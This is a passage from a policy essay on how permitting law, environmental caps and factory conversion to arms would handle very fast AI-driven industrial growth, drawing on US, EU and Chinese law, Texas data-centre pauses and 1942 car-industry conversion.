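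Agencies often miss the two-year limit that Congress set for environmental impact statements in 2023. The median statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, 28 per cent less than in 2020, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025) reports that only 39 per cent of statements finished between 2021 and 2024 took two years or less. Many of these reviews began before the limit applied.

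Full statements make up only about 1 per cent of federal reviews, and people disagree about how much they delay construction. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favours strong regulation, finds that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. The National Association of Manufacturers and the Foundation for American Innovation, which both want faster permits, estimate that federal permitting delays cost American manufacturers about $7.9 billion a year (cited in Contractor, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 Hopes to Modernize Federal*, 2026). Even that is only about 0.3 per cent of the $2.6 trillion of value that American industry adds each year. Doubt about the rules can also cause delay. Many planned chip factories slowed or stalled because nobody knew whether their federal subsidies triggered a review (Morales, *House Committee Advances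 SPEED Act*, 2025).

Delaying a new plant costs relatively little now because capital grows slowly. If a $1 billion plant earns 6 per cent a year, opening it a year late costs roughly $60 million. At the 70 per cent return used in the ownership examples, the same delay would cost $700 million.

In the European Union, the company writes the environmental report, the authorities give the public at least 30 days to comment, and national or regional officials decide on the building and operating permits. The EU's Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 limits permitting to 12 to 18 months for ordinary factories that make clean-energy equipment. China's 2002 law on environmental impact assessment gave officials 60 days to decide on a full report. A company there must also register or clear the project with planners, acquire the right to use the land and get a construction permit. These limits look much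 shorter than the American two-year limit partly because they start after the company has finished its report, while the American limit includes the time spent writing the study.

Tesla has built car factories under both Chinese and European rules. It signed its agreement with Shanghai in July 2018, broke ground the following January, and built the factory in 168 days by Binder's count. At Grünheide, near Berlin, Tesla started building in 2020 and delivered its first cars in March 2022. The regional environment agency let the company build on provisional permits at its own risk, and granted the full permit less than three weeks before the first deliveries. The pandemic probably explains some of the difference in speed, and two factories are too few to compare the two legal systems.

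### Building time and waiting time

Slow construction lowers the growth rate itself, because steel and machines sit in an unfinished plant instead of producing anything. Suppose a builder commits a dollar of steel to a plant that opens $L$ years later. In an economy that grows at a rate $g$, the same dollar could have grown to $e^{gL}$ dollars in the meantime, so the steel in effect costs that much more. Official figures for capital already include ordinary interest $r$ of about 5 per cent, which leaves an extra factor of $e^{(g-r)L}$. Buildings are roughly half of the capital in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so a simplified version of his calculation is

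$$g\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{(g-r)L}\right) = g_0 ,$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate without any delay. With $g_0$ at 0.79, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.58 if $L$ is one year and 0.47 if it is two. Binder's full model gives 0.60 and 0.49. The formula also explains why delay alone can't stop growth. As growth slows, tying up capital becomes less costly, so each further year of delay takes away less.

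$L$ is about half of the construction time because builders add materials gradually until the plant opens, so a four-year build ties up the average dollar for about two years. The table uses the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* for an economy that reinvests everything, runs its factories around the clock and waits about five weeks for equipment.

| Time to build | Average time capital is tied up | Growth rate | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
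|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 0.70 | 12 months | 33 times |
| 1 year | 6 months | 0.66 | 13 months | 27 times |
| 2 years | 1 year | 0.59 | 14 months | 19 times |
| 4 years | 2 years | 0.48 | 17 months | 11 times |

The first row corresponds to building every plant about as fast as Tesla built in Shanghai. If a country in that row and one in the last row started with equal capacity, the slower builder would have a third as much as the faster one after five years. It would take a little over seven years to reach the size the faster one reached in five, though it would still be growing far faster than any economy in history.

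Waiting for a permit need not slow the industry's growth if companies have not yet spent much money, because a company that expects to wait 2.2 years can file 2.2 years early. But an industry that grows at 0.70 a year would be 4.7 times as large by the end of that wait. To keep up, companies would always need pending applications for 3.7 times the existing capacity, and they would have to guess sites and designs more than two years ahead.

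Texas already has a queue of roughly this kind. By August 2026, companies had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to connect more than 1,800 projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres. They requested more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The chair of the state's utility commission said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". In September ERCOT put 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first group study. Filing early protects companies from delay, but officials then have to work out which projects are likely to be built.

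The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants to let builders start some work before they have an air permit. In September 2025 it agreed that a company in Maricopa County, Arizona, could put up the shell of a building before getting one. Its May 2026 proposal would extend this to other non-polluting parts of a plant, such as some foundations and offices (National Law Review, *EPA Proposes Rule to Redefine “Begin Actual Construction”*, 2026). Builders would go ahead "at their own risk", because officials could still refuse the permit or demand changes. The rule was still a proposal in October 2026 (National Law Review, *What’s New in New Source Review?*, 2026).

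Environmentalists object that the public would bear the risk. NRDC's *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air*, a campaign letter, argues that once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a half-finished plant, regulators face overwhelming pressure to approve it. Grünheide makes this plausible, since a refusal in March 2022 would have left a finished factory unable to open.

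High returns would also weaken the threat of refusal. Suppose the shell costs $20 million of a $100 million plant, and building it before the permit is decided lets the plant open six months sooner. At a return of 6 per cent a year, opening sooner is worth $3 million, so building early pays only if the chance of refusal is below about 13 per cent. At 70 per cent a year, opening sooner is worth about $35 million, and building early pays even if the chance of refusal is 60 per cent.

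### What breaks in the office

If construction doubled every year and each reviewer kept handling the same amount of new capacity, an office with 100 reviewers would need 3,200 after five years. Engineers and lawyers would be available to hire, since AI would have taken over much of their current work. But if recruits needed a year of training, the number of reviewers required would double before they could start.

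Applications could grow even faster than construction. In an interview for Forethought's podcast, Samuel Hammond discusses "distributed denial of service" attacks on courts and regulators. The term comes from computing, where attackers crash a website by sending it more requests than it can answer, although each request looks ordinary. A permit office is similarly vulnerable because it has to process every valid application and respond to serious objections. The cost of consultants and lawyers has limited the number of both. With AI, a company could file for 50 sites in order to use one, and an opponent could send a 1,000-page objection to each. Together they could overwhelm the office without intending to.

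Rules that treat effort as a sign of seriousness would stop working. For example, senators introduced a federal permitting bill in September 2026 that would limit lawsuits over environmental reviews. Where the agency had invited comments, people could sue only if they had first raised the issue in a sufficiently detailed comment (National Law Review, *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews*, 2026). When AI can write detailed comments, that requirement would filter out few lawsuits and make the comments much longer.

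The studies would also go out of date. An impact statement compares a plant's effects with the surroundings as they were when the study began, and in 2.2 years the surrounding industry could have grown almost fivefold. Agencies can rely on a study of a whole programme of projects for five years, and the same bill extends that period to ten unless circumstances change substantially. With yearly doubling, they would do so within months, and opponents could argue this in every case.

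### Deadlines, and what happens when officials miss them

Congress has chosen shorter permitting deadlines and fewer lawsuits. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026 (CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*). The law firm Akin's summary, *Senate Unveils Bipartisan Comprehensive Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), lists manufacturing among the projects the bill is meant to speed up.

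The Senate amended the bill before passing it, so the final details may differ. The September version gives an agency 60 days to check that an application is complete and another 60 to decide what kind of review it needs. A full impact statement can take two years, and the remaining permits must follow within about four months. These limits add up to roughly two and a half years. An industry that doubled every year would grow almost sixfold in that time.

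The limits on lawsuits may speed up projects more. Opponents have 150 days to file many kinds of challenge, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). Under the September text, cases over environmental reviews go straight to an appeals court. If the court finds a mistake, it usually has to send the review back to the agency, which has 180 days to correct the mistake while construction continues.

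Clean-energy companies, the oil and gas industry and labour unions supported the law. Critics quoted in the Associated Press's *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026) expect it to lock in fossil fuels and make it harder for communities to challenge projects. A right to sue that cannot stop construction would do little good in an industrial explosion, because a factory could be finished before the agency has to correct its mistake. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in less time than the agency is allowed for the correction.

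A government can go further and treat a missed deadline as approval, as a California law from 1977 does for some building projects. This gives applicants certainty and holds officials accountable for delays, but it rewards companies for overloading the office. If an office can judge 100 applications a year, and applications start at 100 and double every year, it will receive 800 in the fourth year and approve 700 of them unread. Automatic refusal would instead reward opponents for keeping officials busy.

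Charging applicants is a better way to handle speculative filings than either default. In November 2026, Texas regulators proposed a standard contract that would make large electricity users pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them and make non-refundable contributions to transmission. Fees that rose with the number of applications could also pay for reviewers, although a small fee would do little to deter a company that earned 70 per cent a year.

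### Approving many plants at once

Officials could study how much development a site can support before any company applies to build there, so the study wouldn't delay each project. A 2023 EU law requires member states to choose areas for renewable energy, assess the environmental effects for each area as a whole, and then decide on most onshore projects there within 12 months. The approved sites would fill quickly, however. If a government approved as much land as its industry already occupied, a single doubling would use it up, and officials would have to begin the next study before the first companies arrived.

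Approving a design once and letting companies copy it would suit self-replicating industry especially well, because a network that builds copies of itself would repeat the same few plants. An agency could spend a year on the first steelworks and a week checking the site for each copy. But copying would also spread design faults. If the number of plants doubles every year and a faulty pressure vessel goes unnoticed for five years, there may be 32 times as many faulty vessels. Approval could lapse after a fixed number of copies, so that inspectors would have to examine working plants before companies built more.

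In a special economic zone, a government replaces its ordinary rules with a separate set, often with one office that grants all permits. A zone lets officials test fast procedures without risking the whole country, but its neighbours share the air, water and power supply and may have no say. Starbase, a Texas city that SpaceX employees voted to create in 2025, shows how a company can gain influence over local decisions, although it is not a special economic zone. Residents elsewhere in Cameron County have protested against SpaceX's planned $24 billion data centre there. SpaceX still needed an air permit from the state, and a zone would have to keep this kind of outside check.

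AI could read permit applications as quickly as other AI systems write them. It could check that the figures in a filing agree with one another, compare them with satellite images and sensor readings, and review a small firm's application as carefully as a large firm's. The federal government's plans are more modest. The new law directs it to build a single online permit portal by December 2028, according to Contractor's account of the bill.

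Applicants could learn to exploit an AI reviewer by submitting slightly different versions until one passed, and officials would find it hard to tell whether the system was making mistakes. Random audits could help, and they would not need more human work as the number of permits grew. If one permit in a hundred were defective, inspectors who examined 500 at random would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one defect, whether the office had issued 10,000 permits or 10 million. But officials could use the audits only to estimate how common mistakes were, not to find them all, so audits would not be enough for chemical plants and other sites where a single failure could kill thousands.

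Finally, a permit's conditions could tighten automatically as total capacity grew. If a region could bear 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year, ten equal plants could emit 100 tonnes each, and twenty could emit 50. Officials would not need to write new rules after each doubling, though they would still have to set the total. Owners would dislike paying to cut emissions because somebody else had built a plant, and banks might lend them less.

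The new American law takes the opposite approach. Its September text prevented agencies from revoking or altering many permits in force on or after 16 September 2026, with some exceptions, so an agency that wanted a permit's conditions to tighten over time would probably have to write that into the permit from the start. Permits that never change make sense for a company worried about what the next president might do, but in a fast-growing industry they would mean that officials who discovered existing plants were causing harm could act only on plants not yet approved.

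### What happens when residents object

Data centres are the best current test of how governments respond when one kind of building spreads quickly. The United States had more than 3,000 in operation in February 2026 and at least 1,500 more in development, according to Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026).

The federal government has tried to speed up permits. The EPA (2026) said in July that its Acid Rain Program does not cover power plants with no connection to the public grid, so a data centre that generates its own electricity off the grid can avoid both the programme and the queue for a grid connection. The EPA has also created a category of small and medium "temporary" gas turbines, which face lighter rules if they stay at one site for no more than 24 months (National Law Review, *Data Centers and Air Quality*, 2026).

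By 7 October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had banned data centres or imposed a moratorium on them, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). In the November elections, voters in at least 38 jurisdictions chose to limit or ban them. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains that a permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court because it excludes a lawful use of land, so local governments prefer a temporary halt while they write rules. Courts have decided few cases about these moratoria.

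Between January and August, the share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30 to 49 per cent, and 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable with a new one in their area. People who already lived near one held similar views to everyone else, so the opposition does not come only from neighbours.

Local moratoria affect where companies build more than how much they build. Nearly 500 communities are about 1 per cent of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities and townships in the United States, and a company that one county rejects can apply in another. Of the planned data centres, 39 per cent are in counties that don't yet have one. A state can do more to limit total construction because it controls many permits and sometimes the grid.

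Texas shows how quickly that can happen. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted a grid connection (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT responded the same day by suspending its group study and its approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete.

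Only the second pause has clearly ended. The environmental agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, before the audit reports were due on 10 December. No public notice had lifted the grid pause by 28 November. One of the first permits went to SpaceX's data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised a moratorium as soon as she takes office in January.

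Companies in Texas could therefore face three policy changes in six months. If capacity doubled every year, it would grow by about 40 per cent in that time. Builders can allow for a slow rule by filing early, but that doesn't help when the rule changes every few months. They would probably build elsewhere or hurry to finish before the next change.

### Would authoritarian states build faster?

Davidson and MacAskill discuss on Forethought's podcast why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether they could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. An authoritarian government can move residents off a site, ignore their objections and order a bank to lend. The best evidence for such an advantage is that builders in China finish factories at least twice as fast as builders in most Western countries.

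In Binder's table, a country that needed two years to build a plant would grow 19-fold in five years, while one that needed six months would grow 33-fold. The slower country would be about 11 months behind, which could matter in a military rivalry, but better management could recover much of that time.

China's speed may also come as much from its suppliers and experienced crews as from its political system. Many authoritarian governments build slowly, and democracies have built quickly when they wanted to. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany's parliament exempted some gas terminals from the usual environmental assessment, and the first opened at Wilhelmshaven after about 200 days of construction. The United States also removed obstacles by an ordinary vote when it passed its new permitting law, although the law took years to negotiate.

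Authoritarian governments also make some mistakes more easily. If residents cannot sue and newspapers cannot report a leak, officials may learn about a bad design only after companies have copied it many times. Such governments can also reverse policy abruptly, and they may not want private owners to accumulate machines that could make them independent of the state.

The advantage is therefore likely to be largest when a government first decides whether to allow automated factories at all. If voters imposed a three-year moratorium while a rival's automated capacity grew at 0.70 a year, their country would start with about an eighth as much capacity as the rival. Slow permits or slow construction would cause a much smaller loss over the same three years.

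## Limiting the total environmental load

A permit office that judged every plant fairly and on time could still let a region run out of water. Suppose one steelworks takes 1 per cent of a river's dry-season flow. No official would refuse a permit for that reason, even to the tenth such plant. But if the number of steelworks doubled every year, starting from one, there would be 64 after six years, and they would take the river's entire dry-season flow before the end of the seventh.

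Reviews that take two years make the problem harder to see. If officials finished a study just as the river ran dry, they would have begun it when there were 25 steelworks and correctly found that three-quarters of the water was left. Officials could allow for this by adding up the effects of all existing and likely future plants, which lawyers call cumulative effects.

### American law

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) that required American federal agencies to study cumulative effects. President Trump's first administration dropped the requirement in 2020, and President Biden's restored it in 2022. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) then withdrew all of the regulations, on the ground that Trump had revoked the executive order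 that gave the Council power to issue them.

Agencies must still follow the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and their own procedures, but some of those procedures are being rescinded too. In February 2026 the Interior Department rescinded over 80 per cent of its NEPA rules, including the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

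The Supreme Court had already narrowed the act in May 2025, in a case about a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The justices held 8–0 that the federal railway board did not have to study oil wells and refineries that were separate from the line in time or place (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). An agency need not study such separate projects even when it can foresee them, nor any projects over which it has no authority (WilmerHale, *One Year After Seven County*, 2026).

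The justices did not specifically address cumulative effects, and lawyers disagree about how the decision applies to them. Paterson (2026) argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that the question used to be whether an agency could foresee an effect and is now whether the agency has authority over its source. A contributor to the American College of Environmental Lawyers website thinks the Court's instruction to defer to agencies also covers cumulative effects. Duquesne University School of Law's *NEPA, Reconsidered* takes the milder view that agencies must still consider cumulative effects, but only those closely tied to the project and within the agency's power.

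So far, judges have mostly deferred to the agencies. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 13 published cases from 2025 that courts decided after the ruling, and an agency lost outright in only one. One federal appeals court declared that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*.

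Self-replicating industry would fall almost exactly into this gap. The most important effect of a plant that makes machine tools would be the next hundred plants, which other companies would build elsewhere under other agencies' permits. An agency could now approve the first plant without studying the others.

NEPA never limited the total, however, even under the old rules. An agency could find that a steelworks would dry up a river and still approve it, because the act requires agencies to study effects but leaves the decision to them. Other American laws do set limits. In 1978 the Supreme Court used the Endangered Species Act to stop a nearly finished dam in Tennessee that threatened a small fish called the snail darter, but Congress exempted the dam the following year. An industry earning 70 per cent a year would put far more pressure on Congress to lift such limits than one popular dam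 did.

### European law

The European Union requires the developer of a large project to describe how its effects add to those of existing and approved projects nearby. This leaves out plants whose applications are pending, which would be most of the plants in a fast-growing industry. The stricter Habitats Directive of 1992 applies to a network of protected sites covering nearly a fifth of the EU's land. Officials must consider each project "in combination with other plans or projects" and may approve it only once they are sure it will not damage the site, unless there is no alternative and the project serves an overriding public interest.

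The Netherlands has already reached such a limit. Nitrogen from farms, traffic and factories was harming protected heaths and bogs, but Dutch officials kept approving projects because they expected future measures to reduce it. In May 2019 the country's highest administrative court ruled that they could not count on reductions that had not happened yet. The ruling held up some 18,000 projects, including homes and roads. The case shows that a court can enforce a limit on a total, but also that a country that finds out late that it has reached the limit may have no orderly way to decide which projects should go ahead.

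### What would run short first

Mineral shortages would come early but slow growth very little. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of it still in use, so doubling the world's machines and buildings would take about as much again. Miners would have to turn to poorer ore. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that they would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper in an economy twice today's size, and twice as much in one five times the size. The equipment needed per tonne of iron would hardly change. The added difficulty of mining would lower his growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02, which adds about a week to each doubling. He thinks even this overstates the slowdown, since builders could use aluminium for most wiring.

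Mining could do great damage without slowing growth, though. Producing a tonne of copper takes about 200 tonnes of ore today and would take about 400 in the fivefold economy. If aluminium replaced none of the copper, building that economy would require crushing roughly 900 billion tonnes of ore, about nine times the mass of all materials people now extract in a year.

Oil would be the first important resource to run out. According to Binder's main text, a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the reserves, while his appendix puts the limit at about a doubling. The appendix's own figures suggest a limit between the two. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, and adding another economy of today's size would use 700 to 1,000 billion, so the oil could support an economy 2.5 to 3 times as large as today's. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times today's size, and coal would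 not run out at any plausible size.

Climate change would limit the use of coal and gas long before supply did. Burning fossil fuels now releases about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Climate scientists estimate that people can emit roughly 1,000 billion tonnes more and keep an even chance of staying below 2°C of warming. Burning all the coal in the ground would emit about twenty times that much. At today's rate, emissions would reach the limit in about 26 years. If they doubled every year along with industry, they would reach it in a little over four.

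Binder therefore models economies that run entirely on other sources. The table gives his growth rates and the equivalent doubling times, assuming that all output is reinvested and there are no construction delays. Solar and nuclear prices are those that forecasters project for 2030.

| Power source | Growth rate a year | Doubling time | Time to grow 64-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 5.3 years |
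| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months | 7.2 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months | 8.3 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 months | 9.2 years |

An economy without fossil fuels would take about four years longer to grow 64-fold, which would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. The four-year figure overstates the delay because the first row assumes that oil stays cheap. Compared with the second row, nuclear power adds only about a year.

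The solar figure is probably too optimistic. Four hours of storage would not keep a steelworks running through the night, and Binder leaves out long-distance transmission and backup. At 2023 prices the rate falls to 0.37, a doubling in about 22 months. This fits his remark elsewhere that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Storage accounts for most of the drop. Solar panels without batteries would allow a rate of 0.68, but factories would have to stop at sunset or buy power from elsewhere.

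A country that gave up fossil fuels while others kept using them would lose more than the world would if every country gave them up. At the rates in the table, the country would grow to 9.5 times its size in five years with solar power, while a rival with cheap oil and gas would grow to 52 times its size. The gap would narrow once the rival's fuel became expensive, but the country's government might not be willing to wait.

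### Heat

Even clean power would leave a limit on energy use, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. People use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Six doublings would raise human energy use to 1,280 terawatts, about 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

An extra one per cent matters because the Earth's temperature depends on a fine balance between incoming and outgoing energy. Spread over the planet's 510 million square kilometres, 1,280 terawatts is 2.5 watts per square metre, compared with 0.04 today. The carbon dioxide people have added to the air traps about 2.3 watts per square metre. By the usual estimates of how the climate responds, the extra heat would eventually warm the Earth by about 2°C, in addition to any greenhouse warming. A seventh doubling would bring this extra warming to about 4°C.

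The starting figure is slightly too high, because it includes wind, water and solar power, which use energy that would have reached the Earth anyway. Counting only fuel and nuclear power, which supply nearly nine-tenths of the total, six doublings come to about 2.2 watts per square metre, still about as much as the carbon dioxide.

This could happen within about a decade of the start. If the first two doublings took four years and two years, as they do for electricity in Binder's transition model, and each later one took a year, the sixth would end in the tenth year. The heat would stop when people switched the machines off, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere after emissions stop, so a country could correct the mistake quickly if it was willing to close factories.

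Solar power lowers the figure, but how much depends on the ground under the panels. A fuel-burning or nuclear power station releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Electric machines can do the same work with about a third of the energy, so the 1,280-terawatt economy would need roughly 430 terawatts of electricity.

Binder's thin solar film, from the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, would deliver about 40 watts per square metre at a site that receives 200. Bright desert might reflect 30 per cent of the sunlight and the dark film 10 per cent, so the covered ground would absorb an extra 40 watts per square metre. Each unit of electricity would add about one unit of heat to the planet, compared with three from fuel or nuclear power. Over grassland that reflects 20 per cent, it would add about half a unit. Powering the whole economy with the film would add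 0.8 watts per square metre if it were laid on desert and 0.4 if it were laid on grassland, compared with 2.5 for fuel or nuclear power.

### Land and habitat

To supply 430 terawatts at 40 watts per square metre, those panels would need nearly 11 million square kilometres, or about 7 per cent of the world's land. Today's solar farms deliver closer to 10 watts per square metre because they leave gaps between the rows and often stand in cloudier places. They would need about 43 million square kilometres, nearly as much as all the world's farms and pastures. With today's equipment, land would therefore limit solar economies before heat did.

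Nuclear plants need far less land than solar film but produce far more heat, so a government that avoided either the land limit or the heat limit would run into the other. Solar film also needs iodine and caesium for its light-absorbing layer, and known reserves would be enough for only about 100 terawatts, although seawater also contains iodine and a different design might avoid caesium.

Industry would harm wildlife well before it filled the available land. Ecologists often estimate that the number of species a region can support grows with about the fourth root of its area. By that rule, a region that lost half its habitat would eventually lose about 16 per cent of its species, and one that lost nine-tenths would lose about 44 per cent. Most of this loss would not show up in a world average, because companies would concentrate in places with strong sun, ore and ports. The rule is rough,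 but extinction is the only harm on this list that a later government could not reverse.

### Ways to hold down a total

Existing laws already limit several kinds of total environmental load, though lawmakers did not have yearly doubling in mind. The table pairs each tool with a similar law that could serve as a model or be extended.

| Tool | Law that could carry it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
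| Cap on emissions | US Acid Rain Program (sulphur dioxide); EU Emissions Trading System (carbon dioxide) | Heat, land use and plants outside the legal definition |
| Cap on total energy | EU Energy Efficiency Directive, with a ceiling for 2030 | Where the plants go, and how much they pollute |
| Cap on land use | China's rule that farmland may not fall below 120 million hectares | Pollution and heat |
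| Fee that rises with the total | US tax on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Owners who can afford to pay |
| Reserved areas | EU Habitats Directive; the Antarctic Treaty's ban on mining | Air, water and heat that cross the boundary |
| Industry off the planet | Outer Space Treaty and national launch licences | The load from building the first factories on Earth |

Under an emissions cap, the government issues a fixed number of allowances and companies trade them. If the number of steelworks doubles, the price of an allowance rises but total permitted emissions stay the same. The EU's cap on carbon dioxide also falls by more than 4 per cent a year. Like permit conditions that tighten automatically, such a scheme adjusts to growth by itself, which makes it the best prepared of the six. Its main danger is that an automated plant earning a 70 per cent annual return could outbid almost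 anybody, so a government might have to reserve some allowances for hospitals, farms and homes.

The United States has no national cap on carbon dioxide, and Congress would have to create one. For ordinary air pollutants, the Clean Air Act already has a rule that would still work if the number of plants grew rapidly. Where the air fails to meet national standards, anyone building a large new plant must arrange for other sources to cut their emissions by more than the plant will add. Companies could weaken the rule by splitting a large plant into several small ones. A program's definitions can also leave out a whole kind of plant, as the Acid Rain Program's do with off-grid power plants.

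Only a cap on energy use would limit direct heat, since no filter or cleaner fuel can remove it. To keep that heat below 0.5 watts per square metre, about a fifth of the present warming effect of carbon dioxide, the world would have to use less than about 255 terawatts, nearly four doublings from today. The cap should count the heat each source adds rather than the energy it produces, because a desert solar farm and a nuclear plant add different amounts of heat for the same energy.

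The EU has capped its total energy use at roughly 1 terawatt for 2030, which shows that legislators will vote for such a limit. The cap binds the EU as a whole, but each country's share is only indicative. It also covers only one region, while heat affects the whole planet, so a useful cap would have to be part of an agreement between states.

Fees give companies more freedom, but a flat fee would hardly slow an industry with such high returns. Suppose a $1 billion plant earns $700 million a year and emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A fee of $100 a tonne would cut its return from 70 to 60 per cent and lengthen the doubling time by about two months. If the fee instead rose in proportion to total emissions, it would reach $700 a tonne once emissions had grown sevenfold, and take all the plant's earnings. Companies would stop building such plants or switch to cleaner ones before then.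 The American tax on ozone-damaging chemicals rose almost fourfold between 1990 and 1995, but on a fixed timetable. A fee tied to total emissions would need automatic increases, and a legislature could cancel them whenever they began to hurt.

Reserved areas are the simplest to check, because satellites can show factories built on protected land. They are also cheapest to create before the boom, while the land has no mines or power lines and its owners don't expect large profits from it. In 2022 nearly every country agreed to protect 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030. The United States has not joined the underlying treaty, which has no strong means of enforcement. Antarctica has firmer protection, because the Antarctic Treaty countries agreed in 1991 to ban all mining there except for research. Reserves cannot keep out smoke or warm air, so governments would also need a cap.

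Moving industry into space would relieve every limit at once, but launching it from Earth would take an enormous amount of energy. A rocket of Starship's design burns about 500 megajoules of methane for each kilogram it can lift. Launching a billion tonnes, roughly half the world's annual steel production, would take nearly as much energy as the world now uses in a year. Industry could grow large in space only if a small first shipment of machines built the rest from local materials, as the NASA team proposed for the Moon in 1980.

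The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and forbids any state to claim territory there, but it sets no limit on how much can be built. For the Earth to benefit fully from moving industry into space, the products would have to stay there too. An orbiting solar station that beamed power down would warm the planet, because most of the sunlight it collected would otherwise have missed the Earth.

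## Handling factories that can switch to weapons

A factory that meets every limit on water, carbon and heat could still switch from making delivery vans to making armoured cars. Convertible capacity is civilian capacity that its owners or a government can switch to making weapons. Its size depends on how much the factories produce in a year, what share of that production can switch, and how long the switch takes.

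### What factories could make in six months

Let $Q$ be annual output, $s$ the share that can switch and $d$ the delay in years. After $t$ years, if $t$ is longer than the delay, the factories have made

$$W = sQ(t-d)$$

units of arms. Suppose a country's factories make 100 units a year, 40 per cent of that can switch, and switching takes two months. Within six months, they would spend four months making arms at a rate of 40 units a year, which comes to about 13 units. These figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes that a unit of arms takes as much factory time as a unit of civilian goods.

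Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead makes four times as much as its rival. If the leader's output were 400 units a year and the rival's 100, the leader could make about 53 units of arms in six months. The rival would make only 50, even if it could switch all its factories overnight. Slower growth would shrink this advantage. If both economies doubled every 20 months, a two-year lead would give the leader 2.3 times its rival's output.

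The delay matters most at the beginning. If the smaller country could switch its 40 per cent at once and the leader needed two months, the smaller country would be ahead in total arms made for just under three months.

More weapons do not always bring victory, since a country with a few hundred nuclear warheads that could survive an attack might still deter a rival with four times as many drones. On Forethought's podcast, however, Davidson and MacAskill claim that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. This would only work if the rival could not copy the leader's inventions. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, so a 30-year lead would be hard to keep.

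### The car industry in 1942

American carmakers made about 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941. The government ordered them to stop in February 1942, and in 1943 they made 139. By the end of the war, the industry had produced 27,000 complete aircraft, 2.8 million tanks and trucks and nearly 6 million guns, about a fifth of everything the United States made for the war.

Before the conversion of 1942, people disagreed about how much of the American car industry could switch to weapons. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther claimed that idle capacity in car plants could make 500 fighter planes a day, and the companies replied that most of their tools were useless for aircraft. How much could switch depended on the product. Truck plants could make army trucks with few changes, but Ford had to build a new factory at Willow Run, Michigan, to make bombers. It broke ground in spring 1941,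 finished its first complete bomber in autumn 1942 and reached one bomber an hour only in 1944. Many firms had been taking military orders since 1940, so the conversion of 1942 looks faster than it was.

According to Binder, war planners funded Leontief's input-output tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms, and later used his method to study how quickly it could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The US Air Force paid for a table covering several hundred industries until the Eisenhower administration ended the funding in 1953.

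Planners needed the tables because a plant can switch only as fast as its suppliers allow. In the two-industry economy used earlier to explain growth rates, the machine industry uses $30 of materials to make $100 of machines a year. Suppose it switched to armoured vehicles, which need $0.50 of materials per dollar of output instead of $0.30. The materials industry can still deliver only $30, so the plants could make at most $60 of vehicles, even if every machine were suitable. The 2017 American tables list ammunition and guided missiles as separate industries, so a defence ministry could repeat this calculation with real figures.

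Automation would probably raise the share of factories that can switch to weapons. Machinery, metals and construction, which dominate Binder's fastest-growing economy, are closer to arms production than restaurants and clothes shops. General-purpose robots would be easier to switch than specialised machinery. Carmakers in 1942 had to scrap tools designed for a single part and retrain thousands of workers, whereas a robot that welds excavator frames could download instructions for welding gun carriages. An automated arms industry would also need no workers, so a country with a small population could arm itself as heavily as a large one.

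### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

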